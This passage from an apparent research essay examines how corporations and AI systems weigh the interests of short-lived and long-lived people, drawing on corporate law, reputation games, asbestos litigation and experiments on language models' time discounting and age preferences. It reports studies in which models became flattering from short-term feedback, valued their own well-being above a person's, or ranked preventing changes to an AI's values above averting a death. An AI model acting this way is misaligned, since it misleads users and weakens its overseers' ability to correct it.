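The classic account comes from a dispute over Dartmouth College, which the king of England chartered in 1769. According to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, a textbook supplement, the college's trustees later sided with the Federalist Party. When the party's opponents won New Hampshire's elections in 1816, they passed a law creating a new board of overseers appointed by the governor. The old trustees went to court. *The Dartmouth College Case* records that their lawyer, Daniel Webster, relied partly on the charter's wording, which gave the twelve trustees "perpetual existence" as a corporation.

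In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court decided for the college's trustees. Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible" and listed immortality among its most important properties. He meant that a corporation could keep the college's land without transferring it each time a member died, as a group of individual owners would have to.

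A corporation can also keep a promise for longer than anyone lives. Dartmouth's donors wanted their gifts to fund education after they died, and Marshall reasoned that the college stood in their place and spent the money as they would have if they had been immortal. The state therefore couldn't rewrite the charter without the college's consent.

Marshall wrote that immortality gave a corporation like the college no more political power than it would give a natural person. On this view, a corporation's perpetual existence is a convenience for the mortal people it serves. An AI system could likewise hold the family fund's money and keep its promises for a century, without counting its own survival, or the fund's, as a benefit to anybody.

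### Shareholders who leave and shareholders who stay

Unlike the grandmother in the family fund, an 80-year-old shareholder can sell her shares. Suppose a company withholds $10 a share in dividends this year to pay for a project that will bring in $30 a share in twenty years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the $30 is worth $11.31 today. She will probably be dead when it arrives, but if buyers understand the project, they will pay her $11.31 more for each share, leaving her $1.31 better off. The managers don't need to know her age. But if buyers overlook the project, she loses $10 a share and the gain goes to whoever owns the shares later.

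A Delaware case from 2013 shows how a judge deals with investors who want to leave at different times. Trados made translation software. Venture capital funds owned preferred shares, which entitled them to payment before the common shareholders if the company was sold. In 2005 the board, which included several people from those funds, sold Trados for $60 million. Managers and other employees received $7.8 million under a bonus plan. The other $52.2 million went to the preferred shareholders, who had a claim to $57.9 million, so the common shareholders got nothing. Marc Christen, who owned about 5 per cent of the common stock, argued that the board should have kept the company going.

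In the opinion, published by the Delaware Courts, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster started from the premise that a corporation exists forever by default and that the money its shareholders put in is permanent capital. When a shareholder sells her shares, the buyer takes her place and the company keeps the money. Directors must therefore maximise the company's value over the long term, and may end the shareholders' investment only in exchange for something worth more than continuing it.

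Christen still lost. The Delaware Court of Chancery found in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (2013) that the common stock had no economic value before the sale, so it was fair for its owners to receive nothing. A duty to look far ahead didn't make the stock valuable, because the company would have had to outgrow the preferred shareholders' claim, which included accumulated dividends, before the common stock was worth anything.

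Directors owe this duty to the residual claimants, who receive whatever is left after fixed claims are paid. Creditors, employees, pensioners and customers can generally insist only on what their contracts and other laws give them. Laster (2026), in *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco, Inc.*, twice criticised a board for referring to its "stakeholders" when it should have been thinking of its stockholders. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) discusses a ruling that Meta's directors had no duty to protect their shareholders' investments in other companies from harm that Meta caused.

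This would be a bad model for the family fund if its designer chose the residual claimant carelessly. Suppose the two women had fixed rights to certain payments and the foundation received the rest. An AI system that behaved like a Delaware board would pay the grandmother only what the mandate promised her and otherwise work for the foundation. A trustee's duty of impartiality would not allow that.

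Many scholars and executives think managers should favour shareholders who will stay over those who will soon sell. Fried (2015), in *The Uneasy Case for Favoring Long-Term Shareholders*, agrees that this produces more wealth if a company never trades its own shares, but most large American companies buy and sell theirs constantly. Suppose a company has $100 to spend and could invest it in a project that would earn $30 for all its shareholders. It could instead buy back underpriced shares, which would give the remaining shareholders a 40 per cent return at the sellers' expense. The sellers could then invest their $100 elsewhere and earn $10. Managers who serve the long-term shareholders choose the buyback, although it creates $10 of new wealth instead of $30.

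Fried cites an estimate that such trades moved more than $2.3 trillion to long-term investors over forty years. Some of this was only a transfer that destroyed no value, but the people who left still lost money. An AI manager could do the same to the grandmother. It will have better information than she does about what the fund is worth, and if it offers to buy out her future payments in a bad year and she accepts too little, the relatives who stay will gain at her expense.

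Managers' own biases can also lead them to favor the distant future too much. In *Long-Term Bias*, Barzuza and Talley (2020) argue that overconfident executives cling to long-term projects, and that this can cost investors as much as short-term thinking does. In *Long-Term Bias and Director Primacy*, Bainbridge (2020) broadly agrees, but points out that managers also have reason to prefer quick results because their careers are short compared with the life of a company. He doesn't think anyone knows which bias is more common.

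Shareholders also don't gain anything from a company's long life in itself. *What Corporate Law's Emphasis on the Long Term Might Mean* (2016) warns against pretending that investors who want money to spend prefer corporate longevity. They would rather get their money back than have a declining company spend it on staying in business.

### Can reputation protect people who won't be back?

Customers and workers have some protection beyond their contracts, because a company that treats them badly may lose future ones. If this works well enough, a long-lived agent will treat short-lived people well out of self-interest and doesn't need to give them any special weight.

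Suppose a customer decides whether to trust a company, and the company then either honours her trust or abuses it. Each customer buys only once, but later customers learn what happened. Honouring trust earns the company 1 in every round. Abusing it earns 2 once and nothing afterwards, since nobody trusts the company again. If the company's discount factor is γ per round, permanent honesty is worth

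1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

This is at least 2 when γ is at least 1/2, so honesty is worthwhile for any company that values the next round at least half as much as this one.

The customer's lifespan does not appear in the formula. A woman who dies the day after her purchase is as safe from being cheated as one who lives for sixty more years, as long as the next customer hears how the company treated her. The company's prospects matter because γ includes the chance that it will still be trading. If it values the next round at 0.9 but has a 50 per cent chance of closing first, its effective discount factor is 0.45, and it does better by cheating.

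The economist David Kreps showed how the same incentive can work when the managers are short-lived too. He thought of a firm as a name that carries a reputation from one manager to the next (Itoh 2016, *A Retrospective*). *Kreps (1990)* (2010) summarises a version in which a seller buys the name, trades under it for one period and can then sell it for the same price if he hasn't abused it. With the payoffs above, honesty brings him 1 plus the resale price, while abuse brings him 2 and makes the name worthless, so he stays honest if the name sells for at least 1. An AI model about to leave service has no name to sell, so this incentive acts on the company that owns the name.

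Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, found that cooperation can depend on who moves first. In their example, both sides can cooperate or cheat. If the short-lived player moves first, cooperation can last, because the long-lived player can punish cheating immediately and has future dealings to protect. If the short-lived player moves second, or both move at once, the short-lived player always cheats because it has nothing to lose later, so the long-lived player cheats too. Two long-lived players could cooperate in all three versions. A short-lived person may therefore get worse terms, even from an agent that gives her interests full weight, because nobody can hold her to a promise. Paying in advance would be one way around this.

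Distrust can also sustain itself. If every customer expects abuse, nobody buys, and the company has no reason to behave better. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved that a sufficiently patient player can usually escape this distrust if its opponents see even a small chance that it will always act honestly. Suppose customers start with a 1 per cent belief that the company always acts honestly, and refuse to trust it whenever they think honest conduct less than 50 per cent likely. Each time they refuse and then see the company act honestly, their belief more than doubles. After six refusals it exceeds 64 per cent, so they can't refuse a seventh time.

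The argument works only if customers can see how the company behaves even when they don't trust it. In the game above they can't, because a company with no customers has no chance to show that it honours trust. Levine and Fudenberg therefore modify their result for games where players take turns. A new AI service for old people could be stuck in the same way, with no record because nobody has tried it.

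Short-lived people may also be able to replace the long-lived party. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models a series of voters who each decide whether to keep a politician or draw a new one. Some politicians always work hard, and the rest work only to stay in office. If politicians are patient, effort is easy and voters can judge it accurately, both kinds may work hard all the time, but officeholders may also keep shirking from time to time forever. If constant hard work by both kinds isn't possible, voters always end up with a politician of the first kind and keep that person. By analogy, a family that could easily change its AI provider might eventually find a good one. But there is no limit on how long that could take, and an 80-year-old may die first.

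### Harm that comes to light too late

The threshold of 1/2 assumes that abuse is exposed quickly and that the company needs future customers. If abuse stays hidden for n rounds, the company earns 2 per round until its income stops, and honesty is at least as profitable only if γⁿ is at least 1/2. Small changes like this can make honesty less profitable than abuse for all but very patient companies.

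| What happens after abuse | Lowest discount factor at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| Everyone finds out at once | 0.50 |
| Everyone finds out after 30 rounds | 0.98 |
| Each victim has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it | 0.91 |
| Everyone finds out at once, but the company still earns 0.9 a round | 0.91 |
| Everyone finds out at once, but the company still earns 1 a round | None |

The third row could describe a company whose customers are mostly very old. If nine in ten victims die before they discover the harm, only one in ten can warn anyone. In this case, having little time left to live does reduce customers' protection, even though the company never decided to give their interests less weight.

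A long life can even make a company less honest if the company can remove complaints. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) studies players who can erase bad entries from their records, as restaurants sometimes do by paying customers to withdraw reviews. Such a player can always keep its record from getting worse, so it has no reason to behave well once the record is as good as it can be. Pei proves that players with very long expected lives almost never cooperate, whereas players with lives of medium length sometimes can. An AI service that keeps the only record of its own conduct would be in a similar position.

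The harm that the asbestos industry did to workers stayed hidden for decades. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears between 20 and 50 years after a worker first breathes in the fibres. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at its competitor Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Lawyers for injured workers obtained the correspondence only in the 1970s.

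Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969. He sued the manufacturers in October 1969 and died the next year, before the trial. His widow continued the case, and in 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict that the manufacturers should have warned workers like him. A company that discounts at 5 per cent a year treats a $1 million payment due in 40 years as a cost of about $142,000 today. The executives who kept quiet about asbestos in 1935 could also expect to have retired by the time anyone paid.

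Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the asbestos claims it expected. It came out of bankruptcy in 1988 and still sells insulation, so it has outlived many of the people it harmed. Its survival helped victims in one respect, because if it had closed in 1950, they would have had nobody to sue. But the trust that took over the claims paid them in full at first and nearly ran out of money within two years. Since 1995, it has paid claimants no more than about a tenth of what their claims were worth.

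An agent that no longer needs customers has even less to lose from exposure. The last row of the table covers a company that earns as much after a scandal as before it. Honesty is never the more profitable choice for that company, however patient it is. The family fund is close to this case, because it already has its capital and the grandmother can't take her business elsewhere unless the mandate allows it. Concern for reputation may keep the firm that supplies the AI system honest if other families are watching, but it gives the fund itself no reason to treat her well, so the mandate has to require it.

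### An earlier turn

A defendant can gain by delaying a case until the plaintiff dies, and an AI system could discount a short-lived person's interests in the same way. Until California legislators relaxed the rule in 2022, a dead plaintiff's estate could not recover damages for the pain the plaintiff had suffered, so a company could save a large part of what it owed by delaying the trial that long. A committee of federal judges reported in 1991 that long delays in asbestos cases were routine.

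Section 36 of California's Code of Civil Procedure lets some people go to trial sooner. A party over 70 can ask for this preference, and the judge must grant it if that person has a substantial interest in the case and is in such poor health that waiting would damage that interest. A judge may also grant it to a party of any age whose medical records raise substantial doubt that they will live another six months. The trial must then normally start within 120 days, and the judge can postpone it only once, for up to 15 days. Children under 14 who sue over an injury can also get preference, so the rule doesn't depend only on how long someone has left to live.

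The old or dying person gets an earlier turn, but their claim is no larger or easier to prove. A system that weighs everyone equally has good reason to offer that earlier turn. Suppose the grandmother and her granddaughter each have a claim worth 100 units, the system can settle one this year and one next year, and a claim is worth nothing to a person who has died. If the grandmother goes first, the expected total is 199.96 units, because her granddaughter is almost certain to survive the year. If the granddaughter goes first, it is 195.9. The order depends on what each would lose by waiting, so it would change if the granddaughter were about to lose her home.

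Giving dying people an earlier turn works less well when money is running out. In its first years, the Johns-Manville trust paid early claimants in full, which left less for those who came later. To avoid this, many asbestos trusts now move dying claimants to the front of the queue but pay everyone with the same disease the same percentage. The family fund's mandate could likewise require the system to decide the grandmother's requests first, within a fixed number of days, and to calculate the amount as it would for anyone else. This would not help in a rescue where only one of the two women can survive, because the other could not be helped later.

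## What do current AI systems do when benefits differ in timing or lifespan?

A system can give dying people an earlier turn only if it notices who can't wait. Researchers have not tested AI models on this directly, but they have measured how models choose between money now and money later, whether models respect a deadline, and whom models spare in imaginary emergencies. Many of the models tested already have newer versions, and the answers often change with the wording of the question.

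### Money now or money later

Psychologists measure impatience by offering people a small sum today or a larger sum later. They often summarise the answers with the formula that *LLM economicus?* (2024) uses for language models,

V = A / (1 + kD).

Here V is the value today of a sum A that arrives after a delay D, and k measures impatience. As the delay grows, V falls quickly at first and then more slowly, rather than at a constant discount rate. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting.

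In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a standard 27-question test of this kind. One question offers $31 today or $85 in a week. The delays are in days, so k is a daily figure. The human figures come from an earlier study of people with heroin addiction and a comparison group. The researchers also told the two Qwen models, small open-weight models from Alibaba, to answer as a heroin user would.

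| Who answered | k | $100 in 30 days is worth | $100 in 180 days is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with heroin addiction | 0.025 | $57 | $18 |
| Comparison group | 0.013 | $72 | $30 |
| Qwen3-4B, as a heroin user | 0.0041 | $89 | $58 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93 | $69 |
| Qwen3-8B, as a heroin user | 0.0025 | $93 | $69 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | $95 | $78 |

On this test, every model was three to eight times as patient as the comparison group, but a second test of the Qwen models contradicted this. The researchers kept the sum available today fixed and varied the later sum until the model switched its answer. Qwen3-4B's switching points implied a median k of 0.018, making it slightly more impatient than the comparison group. Qwen3-8B switched on only 8 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.057.

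Asking the smaller model to reason before answering made its choices worse. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and its stated reason was that it could use the money immediately. The larger model, playing a heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for $54 rather than take $54 immediately, and described this as practice in impulse control. Sometimes the final answer contradicted the written reasoning. These answers don't seem to reflect a stable level of patience.

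Other experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether models discount consistently. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after one to sixty months. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, and the fit improved with model size. However, the researchers excluded from this analysis any model whose answers did not form a consistent curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that for most models tested, including several that reason before answering, a larger premium for waiting did not reliably increase their willingness to wait. *LLM economicus?* had already described the models of 2024 as "much more irrational than rational" about delayed money.

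*Utility Engineering* treats hyperbolic discounting as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the distant future. But hyperbolic discounting also makes an agent reverse its plans, as the couple Constantine and Patience did. At Qwen3-4B's discount rate (k = 0.0025 per day), $100 today is worth more than $130 in 180 days, which has a present value of about $90. If both payments are delayed by another year, the $130 is worth more, at about $55 compared with $52 for the $100.

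Even the most patient models in the table discount later money at a much higher rate than the risk of death in the family fund example. A k of 0.0016 a day starts out as a discount of about 58 per cent a year, while the grandmother's yearly chance of dying is 4.1 per cent. Human discount rates exceed the risk of death by even more. *Why wait?* (2026) notes that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those researchers observe in people and animals. It also warns that measured discount rates only weakly predict what people do outside the laboratory. A person who prefers $31 today may have a bill to pay or doubt that the later money will come. A language model has no bills and never receives the money, so its answer presumably reflects what it has learned about how people talk about such choices.

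None of these questions includes how long anyone will live, so a patient answer doesn't show whether a system would plan well for the granddaughter or keep her grandmother waiting too long.

### Can a model tell when a payment will come too late?

A second experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues is closer to the grandmother's problem. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most prompts also set a deadline for the investment to produce results. If the deadline is one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 can arrive in time. Each model answered 960 prompts, which combined ten time conditions, three sums, eight descriptions of the situation, two ways of labelling the options and two orders of presentation.

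The table shows how often four of the models chose the later payment.

| Model | 1-year deadline | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47% | 50% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 82% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 100% | 82% |
| Correct choice | Sooner | Sooner | Sooner | Later | Later |

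In about half of the cases, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model that the researchers studied most closely, chose a payment that could not arrive in time. It did so because it nearly always chose whichever option was listed first, and when the researchers swapped the options, it changed its answer in at least 94 per cent of cases. The size of the later payment made almost no difference. Qwen3-4B did worse, because it chose the later payment steadily more often as the deadline moved from six months to five years, even though that payment would still come too late.

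The leading commercial models did much better. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 all chose the payment that would arrive in time in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. Their makers have since released newer models.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models succeeded by following a crude rule of taking the earlier payment whenever the deadline is less than ten years away. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became sensitive to the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, which supports this. The evidence is weaker for Claude Opus 4.7. The later payment arrives after exactly ten years, so a model that had worked out the correct answer would also switch at ten years. Moving the later payment to year seven would show whether the model was following the rule or working out the answer.

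Without any deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later payment 94 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88 per cent of the time. These choices are weak evidence of how much the models discount the future, because turning $20,000 into $100,000 over the extra nine and a half years takes a return of about 18 per cent a year, which few investors would refuse. Even the grandmother, with a 47 per cent chance of living to 90, could expect $47,000 from the later payment if it was worth nothing to her estate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 55 per cent of the time overall, but its choices depended on the order of the options. It chose the later payment 94 per cent of the time when that option came second and 17 per cent when it came first.

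The leading models handled a five-year deadline well, which is similar to planning for a beneficiary who is certain to die in five years. In practice, an AI fund manager would rarely get such a clear instruction. It would know that a beneficiary is 80 and would have to infer that a payment in ten years will probably come too late for her. The experiment did not test whether models make this inference.

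### Making a model more or less patient

The easiest way to change a model's patience is to tell it to be more or less patient. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with a list of eight choices between a smaller or equal sum soon and 20 cents in four weeks. Each model identified the first choice in which it would wait for the 20 cents. The researchers converted this answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, then measured how much the factor changed when they told the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented. The largest possible change was 0.33.

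Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok 3 mini came close to that. The other ten were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 3, DeepSeek-chat, two Llama 3.1 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemma 3 and two Qwen3 models. GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to think of the future. Grok 3 and Gemma 3 gave the same answer in every trial, while answers from GPT-4o and the smaller Llama model were so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compare the two models to random number generators. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and the two that followed the instruction both reason before answering, so newer reasoning models may well do better.

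The models adapted even less to the person they were playing. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok 3 mini chose earlier payments in the middle of a disaster and later ones in the role of a finance minister, which seems sensible. No model's answers depended on whether the person lived in Iran, Europe or the United States. Mazyaki and colleagues see this as a failure of personalisation, but I am not sure it is one. A model that guessed someone's patience from their country would be relying on a stereotype, and one that guessed it from their age might be too. None of the descriptions gave an age, so the experiment can't show whether a model would treat an 80-year-old differently.

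When told to answer as an AI, the two adaptable models chose later payments. A system that kept this preference while working for the grandmother would be handling her money according to its own supposed patience.

Researchers can also change how a model weighs sooner against later benefits by altering its internal activations. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model whose choices had followed the order of the options. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from these numbers whether a text was about the near or the distant future, and at layer 26 it was right 99.2 per cent of the time. The classifier also gave them a direction in the space of activations that runs from short-term to long-term. They added a multiple of this direction to the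 activations at one layer while the model was running, a technique known as steering.

The researchers measured the effect of steering by comparing the probabilities the model gave to long-term and short-term answers. Without steering, the odds were about 1.2 to 1 in favour of the long-term answer. Strong steering at layer 22 raised them to about 4 to 1, a 3.4-fold increase. Steering in the opposite direction made short-term answers more likely. When asked open-ended questions, such as what a team should focus on during a major challenge, the model wrote more about strategy when steered one way and more about immediate problems when steered the other. Slightly stronger steering reduced the quality of the text.

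Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the one where the classifier was most accurate. So the layer where a preference is easiest to detect is not necessarily the best one for changing it. Unlike training, steering doesn't change the model's weights, and an operator can switch it off.

The same model's activations also arranged time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. The model therefore had information about the deadline, but by the time it began its answer, that information had become a simple preference for sooner or later. Steering acts on that preference, so it would make a model that doesn't account for deadlines choose later payments more often, including those that arrive after the grandmother's death. Steering could help correct a general bias, but a fund manager needs a different degree of patience for each beneficiary.

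### Whom do models spare?

The best-known tests of age preference use the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars that must hit one person or group to avoid another. It collected 40 million human decisions from 233 countries and territories. Its scenarios vary nine features, including the age, sex and number of people at risk. Researchers calculate how much each feature changes the chance that someone is spared. For age, zero means no preference, and a positive number means a preference for sparing the young.

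In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave 10,000 of these scenarios to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They also told the models to answer as different kinds of people, such as a religious person or someone with a PhD. The humans in the original experiment favoured the young in every group the researchers compared, whatever their age, income or politics. Giving GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 a persona tended to shift it towards sparing older people. GPT-4o's answers changed less, except when the persona was political.

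The Llama 2 results are less reliable because the model often refused to choose. It gave a usable answer to 68 per cent of the scenarios when playing an older person, but to only 6 per cent when playing a religious person.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the test to 75 model versions from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families. The answers of a model with ten times as many parameters were about 21 per cent closer to people's answers. Models that reason before answering were closer still, especially if they were small.

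Both studies summarise the nine preferences as a single distance from the human average. With no persona, this distance was 0.85 for GPT-4o, 1.02 for GPT-3.5 and 1.23 for Llama 2. A model can reduce the distance by matching people's preferences about pets or jaywalkers while moving further from them on age, so Takemoto's trend doesn't establish that larger models favour the young more strongly. Resembling the human average is also a doubtful goal, because people disagree about whether age should count and the participants were mostly Western.

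Someone may prefer to spare a child because the child has more years ahead, because an old person has already had a long life, or because they feel more protective towards children. The Moral Machine can't separate these reasons, since the younger person has both the shorter past and the longer future. It also offers only a choice between two groups, so a model whose answer would be to toss a coin can only refuse.

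A model's decision can depend heavily on whether it is allowed to choose at random. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models a case in which two patients need the same kidney and one has damaged their health by drinking, smoking, taking drugs or eating badly. The models could give the kidney to either patient or choose at random. On average, models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, and people rated it at 4.42. But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models mostly chose at random. When models reasoned for longer, they chose at random more often, if anything.

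The experiment varied blame, not lifespan, so models might not treat years of life the same way. But it shows that a model may recognise a difference between two people and still refuse to act on it. If the models did the same with the two women, they would give both equal weight when choosing.

### How many of one life for another?

Researchers can also infer what weight a model gives to different people from a large number of choices. In *Utility Engineering*, the researchers repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and fitted a score to each outcome. For N lives or years of type X, the score followed the curve

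U = a × ln(N) + b,

with a and b estimated separately for each type. Two quantities with the same score are worth the same to the model, which gives an exchange rate. By this method, GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. A second comparison used quality-adjusted life years, and there GPT-4o put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

These widely discussed numbers change substantially with how the models are tested. When a critic reworded the questions, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. One of the original researchers also reported that the exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering.

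In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave the same choices to Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, either on their own or as part of a task such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, but for a typical pair of outcomes, the exchange rate was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another (3.68 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6). For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when the choice was part of a school essay. It did so for no region when the question stood alone.

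In the first version of the family fund, the invented weights counted a unit of well-being for the granddaughter twice as much as one for her grandmother. A context effect of 2.47 is larger than that twofold difference. If a family tested its AI manager with plain questions and found equal weights, it could not assume that the system would use the same weights when drafting an investment report.

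The outcomes in this experiment included one death averted and one year added to a life, each in seven regions. Trhlik and colleagues have released all 1.2 million choices, so others could use them to estimate how many added years a model treats as equal to averting one death. This would help measure how models weigh years of life, although the outcomes do not specify people's ages.

### Varying only the lifespan

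In the closest existing experiment, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, 2026) showed GPT-5.4 and about 2,900 Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each character's age at death was drawn at random from 60 to 90, and income, hardship at work and other details varied independently, so the researchers could estimate how much income a longer life was worth. GPT-5.4's valuation was within 50 per cent of the human one, and the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers also estimate that the model identified the life most people would choose in 86 to 92 per cent of pairs.

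This suggests that a model could help estimate a person's stake, such as how much the grandmother would give up for two more years. But preferring a longer life for oneself takes nothing away from anyone else. A model could value long lives exactly as people do and still weigh the two women's interests equally.

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment that asks a model to choose between two beneficiaries who differ only in how long they will live. Such an experiment would be easy to run with the family from the fund. The granddaughter and her dying cousin are the same age, but the granddaughter has longer to live. The cousin and the grandmother have about the same time left, but the grandmother has already lived much longer. A model's choices in the two pairs would help show whether it adds up years or gives priority to short lives. To guard against the problems in the other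 experiments, the researchers would have to swap the order of the options, embed the questions in several kinds of task and let the model choose at random.

They should also ask whether the granddaughter or her equally ill grandmother should get an hour of pain relief. Neither has more to gain from that hour, so a larger stake could not explain a preference for the granddaughter.

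## What training would teach an AI system the right weighting?

If a model gave the hour of pain relief to the granddaughter because she would live longer, its developer would want to train the habit out of it. The discount factor, which controls how much a learning system values later rewards, has less to do with ethics than its name suggests, though it is an obvious place to start.

### The discount factor in machine learning

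In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Designers usually define the total as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If the reward is one unit at every step, the sum is 1/(1 − γ). Engineers call this the effective horizon, because the discounted total equals the undiscounted total over that many steps. The horizon is ten steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. The weight fades gradually, so when γ is 0.99, rewards more than 100 steps away still make up about 37 per cent of the total.

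How heavily a given γ discounts the future depends on the length of a time step. Suppose the family fund's manager makes decisions once a month with a γ of 0.99. Its horizon is about eight years, and it discounts at about 11 per cent a year. If an engineer makes it decide daily and leaves γ alone, the horizon shrinks to 100 days and a benefit a year away keeps less than 3 per cent of its weight, even though nobody's view of the two women has changed. Restoring the old horizon would take a γ of about 0.9997.

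Designers choose γ mostly to make learning work. Pitis mentions research that treats discounting as a tool for optimisation, or for regularisation, which stops a learner from reading too much into limited data. Suppose a payment adds two units of well-being in the month the system makes it, while luck adds or subtracts about one unit every month. Without discounting, luck typically shifts the total over 50 years by about 24 units, which hides the two units from the payment. To reduce that swing to one unit, the system would have to average about 600 trials. With a γ of 0.99, about 50 trials would be enough, and with a γ of 0.9, five or six.

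With discounting, the system learns little about slow benefits. At a monthly γ of 0.99, any effect a training course has on the granddaughter 25 years later counts for about 5 per cent of its full value. A designer may accept this to get a system that learns at all, and still judge the finished system by its undiscounted results.

The reward determines whose interests count. Suppose the system can give 10 units of well-being to the grandmother or 6 to her granddaughter this month. If its reward is the sum of their well-being, it helps the grandmother. If the reward counts the grandmother's well-being at half, it helps the granddaughter, by 6 to 5. If the reward is the growth of the fund, it helps neither. The discount factor γ could be the same in all three cases, and because both benefits arrive in the same month, changing it would not alter the first two choices.

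Developers often train language models with a discount factor (γ) of 1, so the first word of an answer gets as much credit for the final score as the last. This removes discounting only within a training episode, which usually ends when the answer or the task does. What happens to the user afterwards has no weight unless it affects the score.

### Approval comes before the consequences

Much of that score comes from asking people which of two answers they prefer, and they usually reply within minutes of reading them. Suppose the grandmother asks whether she can put off a hearing test for a year. A reassuring answer benefits her by 3 units tonight but harms her by 8 over the following year, as she gradually stops following conversations. A frank answer benefits her by only 1 unit tonight and does no harm later. Over the year the frank answer is better by 6 units, but tonight she prefers the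 reassuring one, and training on her preference makes the next model more reassuring.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when people discussed personal conflicts with a model (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). Those who used a flattering version became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again, so a developer who trained on their ratings would have made the problem worse.

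One remedy is to show people the likely consequences of an answer before they rate it. Liang and colleagues tried this in *RLHS* (2025), using simulated consultations about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Models trained on these hindsight ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ones. Simulating the consequences avoids the wait for real ones, but the quality of the ratings then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

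Waiting for real consequences would create a different bias. If a developer asked users how some advice had worked out ten years later, more than 99 in 100 women who were 20 when they received it could reply, but only 47 in 100 who were 80. The system would learn about twice as much from the young. The developer could count each older survivor's reply twice, but this would correct only part of the error, because survivors tend to have been healthier than those who died.

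A system can also influence the later opinions by which people judge it. *Humans are not agents*, a post about AI control, describes a hypothetical person whose long-term wish is not to live past 100, but who will want, every year, to live one more year. If this person first meets Professor Long, they will settle permanently on the long-term wish, but if they first meet another philosopher, Paul Kurtz, they will settle on the short-term one. An AI system that arranges their diary therefore decides which wish they keep. The person will endorse the result either way, so their later approval can't show that the system chose well.

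*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents should support users' long-term flourishing as well as satisfying their short-term preferences. It calls for randomised trials that follow people over extended use. To tell us about short-lived people, such trials would have to include the very old and the seriously ill, and record how the agents' advice was working before participants died.

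### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user" as well as to immediate interests, without becoming paternalistic. It accepts reliance on Claude that the user would endorse on reflection.

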